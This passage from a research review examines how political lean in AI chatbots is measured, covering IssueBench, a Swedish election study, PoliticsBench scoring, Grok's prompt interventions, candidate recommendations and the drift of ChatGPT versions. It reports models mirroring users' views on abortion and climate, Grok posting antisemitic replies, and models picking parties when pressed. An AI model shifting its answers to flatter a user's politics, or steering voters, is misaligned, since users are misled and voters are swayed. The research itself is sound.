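These changes greatly reduced how often the models took a side, but they didn't remove the lean to the left. The critic had two newer models rescore the answers to the remaining questions, checking whether answers that presented both sides still preferred one. At least some preference for the left appeared in 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 per cent of Claude's. Most of these preferences were mild. On a separate measure of overall leaning, 10.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and none of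 Claude's were solidly left-wing.

The newspaper's three categories can overstate or understate a chatbot's political lean. A tight word limit turns a mild preference into a one-sided answer, and an answer that mentions both sides counts as balanced even if it clearly recommends one.

### Whether models favour the same proposals

Westwood and colleagues and the *Post* compare how strongly models lean. Comparing how models lean on each issue takes many more prompts, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues built *IssueBench*. They extracted 3,916 templates, such as a request for a blog post about X, from real conversations with chatbots and replaced X with political issues. The models' leanings were very similar, and all were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

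Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voting advice questionnaires, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 of the templates, translated into Swedish. The prompts asked for texts such as essays, speeches, letters and tweets. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated every text on a five-point scale from only supportive (+2) to only opposed (-2), with 0 for neutral or balanced text. A model's position on a proposal is its average rating across the templates, excluding refusals.

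With 107 positions for each model, the researchers could calculate the correlation between two models' profiles and the average distance between their positions. The table's first two columns average these two measures across each model's comparisons with the other five. The other two columns count the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral and those on which at least half were supportive without reservation.

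| Model | Correlation | Distance | Mostly neutral | Mostly only supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 31 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 0.26 | 11 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.24 | 43 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22 | 31 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.77 | 0.43 | 77 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 9 | 50 |

Low correlations with Grok pull down the other models' averages. Without Grok, the ten remaining pairs of models have an average correlation of about 0.85. These models come from three American companies, a French one and a Chinese one, and the subject was Swedish domestic policy, so this is a strong case of models from different developers having similar issue profiles.

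GPT's positions correlate with the other models' almost as well as Mistral's do, yet GPT is the furthest from the others. Hedging explains how both can be true. Suppose one model's positions on three proposals are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, and a second model hedges, supporting each half as strongly, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their correlation is 1, but their positions differ by 0.5 points on average.

GPT's results resemble this example. Bruinsma and colleagues' figures imply that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral are on average 0.18 points apart, while GPT is 0.39 points from them and Grok 0.30. Grok is closer to the group than GPT is, but it ranks the proposals differently. GPT seems to prefer much the same proposals as the group but to write about them more cautiously.

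Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. On a proposal to make health and education staff report undocumented migrants, it scored 1.22, compared with an average of -0.03 for the other five models. It was also more supportive of a public ban on burqas and of prison sentences for children. Part of this gap could come from a general tendency to argue for whatever the prompt names, since Grok wrote purely supportive text more often than any other model. But that tendency can't explain why it opposed a third legal gender (-0.46) when the others supported one (0.83 on average).

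Despite their common profile, the models showed no clear party preference. The Social Democrats were the closest party for all six, though Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The distances are also hard to interpret for a model that hedges. Parties' positions were always 1 or 2 points from zero, so a model that gave only neutral answers would be closest to the party with the mildest views.

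One of the prompts that Bruinsma and colleagues call neutral is for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, a wording that invites support. Under these prompts, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The proposals came from both the left and the right, so this tendency to support them isn't a left-wing position. But if all the models follow some leading phrases more readily than others, their profiles will correlate for reasons unrelated to politics.

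### When the prompt already leans

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) measured how much a template can contribute by comparing templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real user questions as examples. Both sets covered immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts. Each set included requests for a piece of writing, information and an opinion, from neutral users and users on either side.

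Chalkidis asked three people to rank prompts by how likely a real person would be to type them. They ranked real prompts first 39 per cent of the time, Claude's prompts 36 per cent and templated ones 25 per cent. He then gave both sets to GPT 5.4 mini and had three other models rate the answers from -2 to +2, with zero as neutral.

Across the 18 combinations of topic and request from a neutral user, answers averaged 0.48 points from zero with the templates but only 0.07 with Claude's prompts. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85 per cent of the divergence. Answers to requests for information about climate change leaned 1.63 points towards urgent action with the templates and 0.39 with Claude's prompts. The neutral template referred to "the appropriate policy response", and Chalkidis argues that the model treated this as a sign that the problem was severe. The Ukraine template mentioned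 "the Russian invasion", which may suggest that Russia is in the wrong.

Grok 4.3 gave similar results. Templated studies such as IssueBench and the Swedish one may therefore overstate how far models are from neutral, at least on issues that are hard to name without implying a view.

The lower figure isn't necessarily the right one, however. Chalkidis defined neutral prompts as even-handed, and even-handed questions probably encourage even-handed answers, whereas real users often reveal what they think. GPT 5.4 mini's answers to Claude's pro-immigration requests for information moved 0.78 points in that direction, while its answers to the restrictive requests stayed within 0.04 points of zero. A test using only Claude's neutral prompts would have missed this difference, because those answers were also close to zero.

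The type of request also mattered. The model largely complied when asked to write a text for either side of the immigration debate. Its texts for open immigration scored 1.82 points in that direction, and its texts for restriction scored 0.85 points in the other. Chalkidis sees this mainly as a sign that the model follows instructions. A study of essays and speeches may therefore find strong positions that would not appear if users only asked for information.

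Raters perceived less slant when Westwood and colleagues added a simple request for neutrality to the prompt, and the effect was strongest among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab. The default lean in free-text answers therefore seems easy to change with an instruction, although the experiment measured only perceived slant.

### What the scoring counts as left

The definition of left and right can shift a placement as much as the prompt can. One example is *PoliticsBench*, the role-play test in which Grok's average was too uncertain to count as right-leaning. Each scenario has four stages with rising pressure to take a stand, and at each stage the model writes its character's private thoughts and a response. In one scenario, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, a privacy group asks the character to sue, crime falls, and the police then wrongly flag the character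 as a suspect.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of the eight tested models, then graded the text from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five traits count as liberal, such as egalitarianism, and five as conservative, such as deference to authority. The overall score is

score = Σ wₖ (sₖ − 10),

where sₖ is the grade for trait k and wₖ its weight, between 0.875 and 1.125 in size and negative for the conservative traits. The seven models other than Grok scored between 25 and 39, which is clearly left of centre on this scale.

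But one of the conservative traits is moral certainty, and one of the liberal traits is "nuanced pragmatism", which means balancing competing considerations. Hedging therefore moves a model to the left on this scale, whereas on most political scales it moves a model towards the centre. The researchers describe the responses as largely non-committal, so the effect could be considerable. Based on the published grades, these two traits contribute about 7 of Claude's 25 points and lower Grok's score by about 5. Without them, the seven models would still lean left, with scores between roughly 17 and 34, but Claude would be much closer to the centre.

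Grok's grades also show that a single score can describe a model poorly. Grok scored lowest of the eight models on deference to authority, which counts as liberal, while its conservative points came mostly from individual responsibility (18.6 out of 20) and moral certainty (17.6).

The paper gives two overall scores for Grok, -7.8 and -22.7. The first is the average over all scenarios and stages, and applying the weights to Grok's ten average grades reproduces it. The second appears in the text without explanation. It doesn't match Grok's average at any one stage, since the reported changes between stages imply about -2 in the first stage and -11 in the last. The same passage gives a range of 19 to 39 for the other seven models, although the lowest score in the results table is 24.8. The -22.7 score and this range may come from a different run or an earlier version of the scoring. The published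 data support -7.8.

Pressure over several stages did little to change the models' positions. The average shift from the first stage to the last was 0.6 points on a 200-point scale, and the largest was Grok's 8.4-point move to the right. Models with left-wing scores did not give left-wing answers to every question. All the models would have let speakers with extreme views give a talk, and nearly all opposed teaching gender theory in elementary schools at every stage, though GPT was non-committal at first. The models disagreed about a 25-dollar minimum wage.

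Using a model as the rater, as PoliticsBench does, makes large tests affordable, but its ratings may differ from people's. On the *Post*'s task, the newspaper's classifier agreed with the reporter in 98 per cent of cases, and a newer OpenAI model later matched 178 of the reporter's 180 labels in the LessWrong replication. However, deciding whether a 30-word answer contains a left-leaning argument is fairly simple. Judging the slant of a longer answer is harder, and in *AI's Political Architecture* Hall writes that models' ratings of slant often diverged from those of Americans.

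A model that leans left might rate a mildly left-wing answer as neutral. To reduce this risk, Chalkidis used judges from three developers whose models he was not testing and took the majority verdict. The judges agreed closely, but they would also agree if they all shared the same lean. Comparing their ratings with people's ratings is a better check. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 responses for two human coders but had not finished that comparison when they released their results.

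Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four methods into a single score, arguing that each is open to criticism on its own. Combining methods makes a model's placement depend less on any one rater or format, but it can hide large differences between formats. For example, in 2026, OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers of the six models in the *Post*'s 30-word test in English, while in Sweden its model wrote neutral text on more proposals than any of the other five.

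## Grok and other models whose developers wanted a different placement

Most developers say they want a neutral chatbot, so their models' leftward lean is presumably unintended. Two companies wanted something different. xAI (now SpaceXAI) promoted Grok as a corrective to left-leaning chatbots, and the social media site Gab markets Arya as a conservative chatbot. If even these models landed near the others, the common position would seem hard to avoid. Grok is the better test case because researchers have examined it far more often than Arya.

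### What xAI wanted and what it changed

xAI's leadership, above all its founder Elon Musk, presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke". According to Timoneda, the company promised in 2023 to make Grok more politically neutral, after an early audit by Rozado had found that it leaned left. By 2025, Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* describes Musk as having shaped the models in his own ideological image.

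Some of xAI's interventions are public because they concerned the system prompt. In May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts. In early July, it added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after the account had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI mainly blamed other instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and said that the underlying model was not the cause. Such prompt changes may not show up in tests through the API.

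xAI also used Grok to write an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which it launched in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to what Musk calls "Wokepedia". Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world. They took the politicians' ideology from expert codings of their parties, and had Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek rate each article from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor" of its subject. The four models rated 39 per cent of the Grokipedia articles as biased in one direction or the other, compared with 30 per cent for Wikipedia. Grokipedia was particularly kind to economically right-wing politicians and harder on socially liberal ones, while Wikipedia favoured the socially liberal.

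Grok also rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though by a much smaller margin than Claude did. This suggests that the ratings don't only reflect left-leaning judges seeing bias in any text to their right. It also suggests that xAI produced text with a different slant from the one Grok prefers when asked to judge neutrality. The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia, but 86 per cent of ratings stayed exactly the same when they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles.

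### Why tests of Grok disagree

At first glance, Grok appears to have moved steadily to the right. In October 2024, Rowley asked five chatbots whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris had the "right" platform on a series of issues (*The AI Chatbots Are Rooting for Kamala*, 2024). With one exception, all of them, including Grok, always chose Harris. In November 2025, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) gave Grok sample ballots, and it recommended voting Democratic. By October 2026, a newer Grok mostly recommended Republicans in a much larger test.

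Part of this may be a real change between versions. But the tests also asked different questions, and results differ even for a single version, Grok 4.3. In the *Washington Post*'s test, it gave only left-wing arguments slightly more often than only right-wing ones. In Sweden, its answers were closest to the Social Democrats' positions, as were every other model's. It scored right of centre on the Political Compass Test, and it took mostly conservative positions in Timoneda's conversations about abortion.

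As a hobby project, a systems engineer in Denmark who goes by Zapador gave the Political Compass test to many models, at least five times each, and plotted the averages. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, reports that most models fell well within the left-libertarian quadrant and that only Grok differed significantly. Of the three Grok versions, Grok 4.3 was the furthest right, Grok 4.5 was next, and Grok 4.6 was the closest to the centre line.

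Read as a series, these results would mean that Grok moved back towards the centre in 2026. The evidence for this is weak, because each result is an average of about five runs with no published spread. One or two changed answers on economic statements could account for the gap between neighbouring versions. A position near the centre can also come from strong answers in opposite directions, which seems to be common with Grok.

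The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 leaned left on many topics in the *Post*'s test but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public stance. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on particular subjects. The Swedish results are compatible with that, since Grok differed most from the other models on gender, migration and crime. A questionnaire with many items on those subjects will therefore place Grok further right than one about taxes and health care.

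Grok's answers also vary widely between scenarios. Given the average and spread PoliticsBench found, a new test of ten similar scenarios would place Grok left of zero about one time in five, even if the model had not changed.

Grok doesn't consistently favour the right in other countries either. In January 2026 researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) asked five AI assistants, in four languages of Spain, which party to vote for given one of 61 concerns, such as housing or immigration. According to UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?*, Grok recommended parties in 35.8 per cent of its answers, second only to ChatGPT with 43.2 per cent. All five assistants recommended the PSOE, Spain's centre-left governing party, more often than any other party. The PSOE's prominence might explain some of this, though the assistants also frequently mentioned the right-wing party Vox.

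Before Israel's October 2026 election, a ynet reporter gave four chatbots the same preferences, including a hard line on security, a free market and the separation of religion and state. According to ynet's *מול אותן עמדות, המלצות שונות* ("Same positions, different recommendations"), Claude and ChatGPT put Gadi Eisenkot's party first, Gemini chose the list of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, and Grok chose the Democrats, Yair Golan's left-wing party. One reporter's profile can't establish a lean, but the result doesn't fit easily with the idea that Grok favours the right everywhere.

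### When the models had to choose a candidate

The clearest evidence that Grok can differ from the other models comes from Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The researchers instructed the models to give one name and not to hedge or list both sides without deciding. They queried each model three times per race through the API, with web search available.

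IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok recommended Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT recommended Democrats in 97 per cent. In *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), the Taiwanese journalist 林 (Lin, 2026) examined Convovo's published data and found that these percentages leave out many answers, because they cover only those that named a candidate from one of the two main parties. The full counts can be calculated from his figures.

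| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Grok recommended a Republican in 66 per cent of all its answers, including refusals, and GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 per cent. Both refused in more than a fifth of cases, although the prompt told them not to. They chose the same candidate in fewer than 10 per cent of races, but this adds little, because their opposite party preferences would produce about the same rate even if they ignored the individual candidates.

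The percentages show the direction of a preference much better than its strength. If a model rated every Democrat at 51 out of 100 and every Republican at 49, it would choose the Democrat every time, so a modest lean can look extreme when a model has to choose between two candidates. Grok's recommendations also depended on more than party. Parikh said it was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment or Nazi sympathies.

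Before choosing, GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also looked up Democratic candidates more often and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents, whereas Grok was more likely to search for both.

Grok cited nonpartisan election sites such as Ballotpedia, but it also cited X in 41 per cent of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 per cent. GPT often used Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. The last three have content partnerships with OpenAI, and xAI has ties to X, so the developers' business relationships may have influenced which sources the models used.

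Parikh then turned off web search for a sample of 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. In a later run that covered all 479 races three times each, Grok refused every time in 441 races and GPT in 43, according to Lin. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, the numbers set during training, while Grok's comes from its search terms and sources.

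This seems right for GPT, since its preference persisted without search. The conclusion about Grok is less certain. Refusals don't show which candidate it would have picked, and three Democratic choices are too few to establish a lean. Lin notes that the researchers also changed two things at once, removing search and adding names and parties to the prompt. And if Grok itself decides to look up immigration and crime, its choice of search terms could also come from training.

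Hidden instructions are another possibility. Convovo did not add a system prompt, but every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra input tokens that the researchers could not read or remove. These tokens might only describe the search tool, or they might include instructions for handling politics.

### The same question in the app

When Convovo put the same question to the consumer apps, ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI said in response to the study that the API doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users experience. Parikh answered that simple prompts could get around the apps' safeguards, and that the recommendations then largely matched his earlier results.

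Independent evidence supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT rarely makes voting recommendations. In the days before the election, researchers sent questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 users in five states with close Senate races. Judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The prompts named a priority, such as the cost of living, but were less blunt than Convovo's in demanding an answer.

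A week after the election, the researchers repeated the experiment, asking whom the users *should have* voted for. ChatGPT now named a better match, usually a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Before the election, 78 per cent of the answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but afterwards none did. The product around the model thus seems to have suppressed a preference that appeared through the API, though the change to the past tense may also have made the question seem less sensitive.

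The gap between API and app answers varies with the kind of question. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic also objected to API testing in a study of errors in chatbots' election information, but the researchers had compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them similar. That study was mostly about accuracy, whereas Convovo asked for candidate recommendations. Its API results describe what Grok does when a programmer demands a choice, and Grok's users would normally have seen a refusal.

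### Answers that change with the user

Timoneda's experiment suggests that Grok has several positions on some topics, depending on what the user has revealed, whereas all these placements are based on the assumption that it has one. His scripted users expressed a view on abortion over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He ran 50 conversations for each type of user. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

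To measure how far a model mirrors its users, he coded them from -2 (strongly conservative) to +2 (strongly liberal) and estimated

stance = a + b × identity + c × pressure,

where pressure counts how often the user has pressed for an answer. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a b of zero, and a positive b means that answers move towards the user's view. For Grok 4.3, b was 0.73, which amounts to about three points between the two ends of the identity scale.

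GPT-5.5 mirrored its users about as much, with a b of 0.79, but over a different part of the scale.

| Average stance on abortion | Strongly conservative users | Strongly liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Strongly liberal users of Grok got more restrictive answers on average than strongly conservative users of GPT. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals something close to a compromise, while GPT did the reverse. Before the direct question, Grok was the only model that argued against liberal users.

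These averages leave out Grok's refusals, which made up 85 per cent of its answers on abortion. When users had revealed nothing about themselves, Grok refused 98 per cent of the time and gave exactly neutral answers the rest of the time. An ordinary test, which includes no information about the person asking, would have placed Grok in the centre.

One weakness is that the estimate uses only 122 usable answers from Grok. Filling in the refusals with the most unfavourable values could make b negative. The result did hold under a less extreme assumption, that changing users' politics never makes Grok more likely to answer some of them and less likely to answer others.

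Grok almost always answered questions about climate change, so refusals are not a problem there. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, it scored 9.6 when it knew nothing about the user, 6.8 with strong sceptics and 8.4 with users who strongly accepted the evidence. The last figure is odd, because mirroring alone should have kept Grok near 10 with those users. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral stayed above 9.8 with both groups.

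Grok was also the only model whose answers on gun control followed the user's views on abortion, although the user had not mentioned guns before. But on Catalan independence, it favoured Spanish unity whatever the user thought.

Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 five months later. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the first question and the first follow-up. When pressed further, it took a position most often with liberals, including 56 per cent of strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 took a position on the first question with 34 per cent of strongly liberal users, and by the last follow-up it did so with 62 per cent of moderate conservatives.

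The positions changed as well. Grok 3 agreed with users on both sides, and its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals but still agreed with conservatives. Its answers to strongly liberal users scored between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed it, and its answers to strong conservatives scored 0.8. (Only GPT-5.5 rated the answers in this comparison, so the figures differ slightly from those in the table.)

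A researcher who counted refusals as neutral would have seen almost no change in the average, from 5.1 to 4.7. Timoneda's comparison is good evidence that the releases differ on this one topic, but it can't show whether xAI intended the difference. The Grok 3 conversations also took place before he registered his study plan, and nobody can repeat them because xAI no longer offers that model.

### Marketing and actual placement

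The Decoder reports that Gab advertises Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". In the *Post*'s test, however, half of Arya's answers argued only for the left. The slogan doesn't make clear whether Gab trained its own model, fine-tuned someone else's or just wrote a system prompt. A small company would probably start from an existing model, so Arya may have kept most of that model's politics. Either way, Arya's result is a reason not to infer a chatbot's placement from its maker's intentions.

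Technical difficulty alone can't explain Arya's result. Rozado points to studies in which relatively cheap fine-tuning on politically skewed text moved a model to the left, the centre or the right. But a company that sells a general assistant may not want a model that takes the conservative side on every question. xAI promised neutrality in 2023, and a Grok that argued for the right on everything would not have been neutral either.

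Grok differs from the other models on gender, migration and crime, responds differently to conservative and liberal users on abortion, and recommends Republicans when it has to search for a candidate and name one. On many other questions it still gives left-leaning answers. In the Swedish test, its pattern of answers across issues was also the least like the other models', which fits changes to particular topics better than a uniform shift to the right. Such changes could come from training, hidden instructions or the choice of search sources, and testers outside the company can rarely determine which.

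## The same questionnaire repeated on successive ChatGPT versions

The first claim that ChatGPT was moving towards the centre came within weeks of its release. Rozado tested it on 6 and 24 December 2022 and tentatively concluded that OpenAI was correcting a lean to the left. After an update on 9 January 2023, he ran a larger set of 15 political tests, and 14 gave left-leaning results. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is politically left-wing*, he then described his December results as preliminary and based on limited data.

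In *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023) repeated seven of Rozado's tests in May 2023 on the 1 March snapshot of GPT-3.5. They ran each test 20 times through the API and found a much weaker lean on two of the tests for which they compare figures.

| Test | Rozado, mostly 9 January version | Fujimoto and Takemoto, 1 March snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| IDRLabs political coordinates | About 30% left, 45% liberal | 2.8% right, 11.1% liberal |
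| Political spectrum quiz | 75% left, 30% libertarian | 16.9% left, 4.9% authoritarian |

They suggest that OpenAI's updates had removed the clear left-libertarian orientation. But on the Political Compass Test the same snapshot still scored 30 per cent left and 48 per cent libertarian, or about (-3, -5), compared with Rozado's (-5, -5) from early 2023. Unlike the other tests, the compass has no neutral option, and most of the snapshot's answers on the IDRLabs test in English were neutral. The update may therefore have made ChatGPT more likely to choose a neutral answer when one was available, without changing which side it took when it had to pick one.

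The scoring probably added to the effect. Fujimoto and Takemoto kept only the most frequent of the 20 answers to each question, so a question with 11 neutral answers and nine left-wing ones would have counted as neutral. Hedging doesn't fully explain the results, though, because in Japanese the snapshot mostly agreed or disagreed and still came out only 11 per cent left and 8 per cent liberal. Its left-wing and right-wing answers must have largely cancelled out.

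### A baseline made of party supporters

In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) tried to avoid relying on the compass's coordinates by comparing a model's default answers with those it gave in the role of a Democrat or a Republican. If the default answers resembled one role much more than the other, they took this as a bias towards that party.

They collected 100 rounds of answers to the 62 compass statements, shuffling the order each time, and coded the options from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They then applied a bootstrap, a method of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data:

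1. For each statement and role, draw 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, allowing the same answer to come up more than once.
2. Calculate the average of the draw.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the mean of the 1,000 averages.

That mean is practically the same as the plain average of the original 100 answers. What a bootstrap adds is the spread of the 1,000 averages, which shows how much the result would vary if someone collected another 100 rounds. Finally, Motoki and colleagues fitted a line across the 62 statements,

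default answer = a + b × answer in the role.

The correlation between the default answers and the Democrat's was 0.96. For the Republican it was -0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The default answers also correlated strongly with those of a Lula supporter in Brazil (0.97) and a Labour supporter in Britain (0.98).

These correlations indicate the direction of the model's lean much better than its size. The default answers correlated almost as strongly with those of a *radical* Democrat (0.94), although the slope b fell from 0.84 to 0.60, so the correlation could miss a later version that only hedged more. The design is also weak for measuring drift because the model itself generates the Democrat's answers. If an update changes both the default answers and how the model portrays a Democrat, the correlation might not change at all.

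In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that Motoki and colleagues had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, instead of ChatGPT. The prompt also contained dozens of statements and, for each one, asked for the model's own choice, then a Democrat's, then a Republican's. When Colin Fraser reversed the order of the two parties, the model's own choices agreed with the Republicans most of the time.

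This is a serious problem because it suggests that the model partly matched each answer to the one next to it. Motoki and colleagues ran a control with 62 politically neutral questions, and the answers in both roles agreed strongly with the default answers. But that control couldn't have detected the problem, since a Democrat, a Republican and the model should all answer neutral questions alike. Their result is consistent with other early placements of OpenAI's models, but it's a weak baseline for measuring later change.

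Narayanan and Kapoor also put the 62 statements to ChatGPT as open questions. GPT-3.5 gave a direct opinion on 24 and refused on 33, while GPT-4 gave a direct opinion on five and refused on 52. When they made ChatGPT pick a multiple-choice option, both versions answered directly about 80 per cent of the time. On open questions, then, the versions differed mainly in how often they took a position, and a forced-choice questionnaire would have shown almost none of that difference.

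### Two versions under one name

The dispute over which model Motoki and colleagues tested matters because behaviour can change greatly between versions with the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy in distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task.

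GPT-4 also became less willing to answer opinion surveys and sensitive questions over those three months. A researcher who gave it the same political questionnaire in March and June would have had a different set of usable answers each time, and that alone could have changed the average.

Random variation is unlikely to be the main cause of such large changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues repeated their questions to a single version, the answers differed 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. The same paper describes a more recent case. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an API name that OpenAI can point at a new version without notice, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Neither study measured political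 placement, but both give good reason to put little weight on a comparison that names only "ChatGPT" and a date.

### A shift to the right within the left

The best-known claim of political drift comes from *“Turning right”?*, a paper the press covered widely in early 2025. Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025) gave an adapted Political Compass Test to older and newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found a statistically significant shift to the right over time, although every version stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant. Headlines about a chatbot "shifting right" are compatible with both findings but make the second easy to miss.

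The rightward shift appeared on both the economic and social axes and was significantly larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*. Hedrih (2025) reports in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* that Liu and colleagues used the models' default randomness setting, kept earlier answers from influencing later ones, and sent the prompts from three accounts in case the account made a difference.

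Their abstract reports the statistical significance of the shift but not its size. A bootstrap comparison of two versions resamples the runs of each, subtracts one average from the other, and repeats this many times. The shift is significant if nearly all the differences point the same way. With enough runs, even a tiny difference will pass this test.

How tiny depends on the number of runs, and accounts of that number differ. Liu and colleagues refer to a dataset of over 3,000 tests. Hedrih describes 3,000 responses from each model, and Desmarais, in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*, describes over 3,000 repetitions of the questions with each model. The table shows what each account would imply if a version's score typically varied by one point between runs (the standard deviation). The middle row assumes four versions.

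| Reading | Complete questionnaires per version | Smallest difference that would be significant |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 single answers per version | 48 | 0.40 points |
| 3,000 questionnaires in total | 750 | 0.10 points |
| 3,000 questionnaires per version | 3,000 | 0.05 points |

Reversing one economic answer moves the result by about a point, so a version that reversed a single answer in about one run out of 20 would shift the average by 0.05 points. Rewording the question had a far larger effect on GPT-3.5 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

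Running the questionnaire 3,000 times gives a very precise position for one version, but a claim about change over time depends on comparing versions, and more runs cannot make up for having tested only a few. OpenAI's releases probably differ a little in their politics for accidental reasons. If each release were independently as likely to land to the left of the one before as to the right, two product lines would both move right a quarter of the time. The real chance is perhaps higher, because OpenAI may have used some of the same new training material for both.

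The format of the compass is another possible explanation. Since a model cannot answer "neutral", it can only become more cautious by choosing "agree" instead of "strongly agree", or "disagree" instead of "strongly disagree". With 18 equally weighted economic statements and evenly spaced options, a version that strongly took the left's side on 14 and the right's on four would score -5.6. A version that took the same sides mildly would score -1.9, which would look like a large move to the right even though no answer had changed sides. A careful comparison should therefore report how many answers changed sides along with the average score.

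### Explanations for the shift

Liu and colleagues offer several technical explanations. OpenAI may have trained the newer versions on different data or adjusted its moderation filters for political topics. Parameters and feedback might also have combined to produce unplanned effects. Or the models may have adapted to their users, which would fit the larger shift in GPT-3.5, the version with more users. In that case, the shift could reflect changes in society or in what people ask about during events such as the war in Ukraine.

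The argument about users is weak. A snapshot doesn't learn from its conversations, so users could have affected a later version only if OpenAI trained it on material from those conversations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ in many other ways, and two products are too few to single out the number of users as the cause. Using fresh conversations and several accounts rules out some influences during the test but doesn't show what the models were trained on.

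The other explanations are hard to check because OpenAI doesn't disclose enough detail about its training data or filter settings. Liu and colleagues state that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets", yet they also list different training data as a possible cause. These statements are consistent if the first means only that they found no direct link. But outsiders can't rule out such a link without access to the datasets.

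The scores also cannot show whether OpenAI intended the shift. The researchers did not connect it with the technology industry's embrace of Donald Trump, though Gizmodo notes the temptation to do so. OpenAI had already promised in early 2023 to reduce ChatGPT's biases, and Fujimoto and Takemoto thought that this effort might explain their own results. A deliberate political correction, a general instruction to sound less opinionated, and an unintended effect of new training data could all move the average in the same direction. Telling them apart would require OpenAI's rating guidelines, or versions of the model that differ in only one stage of training.

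### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

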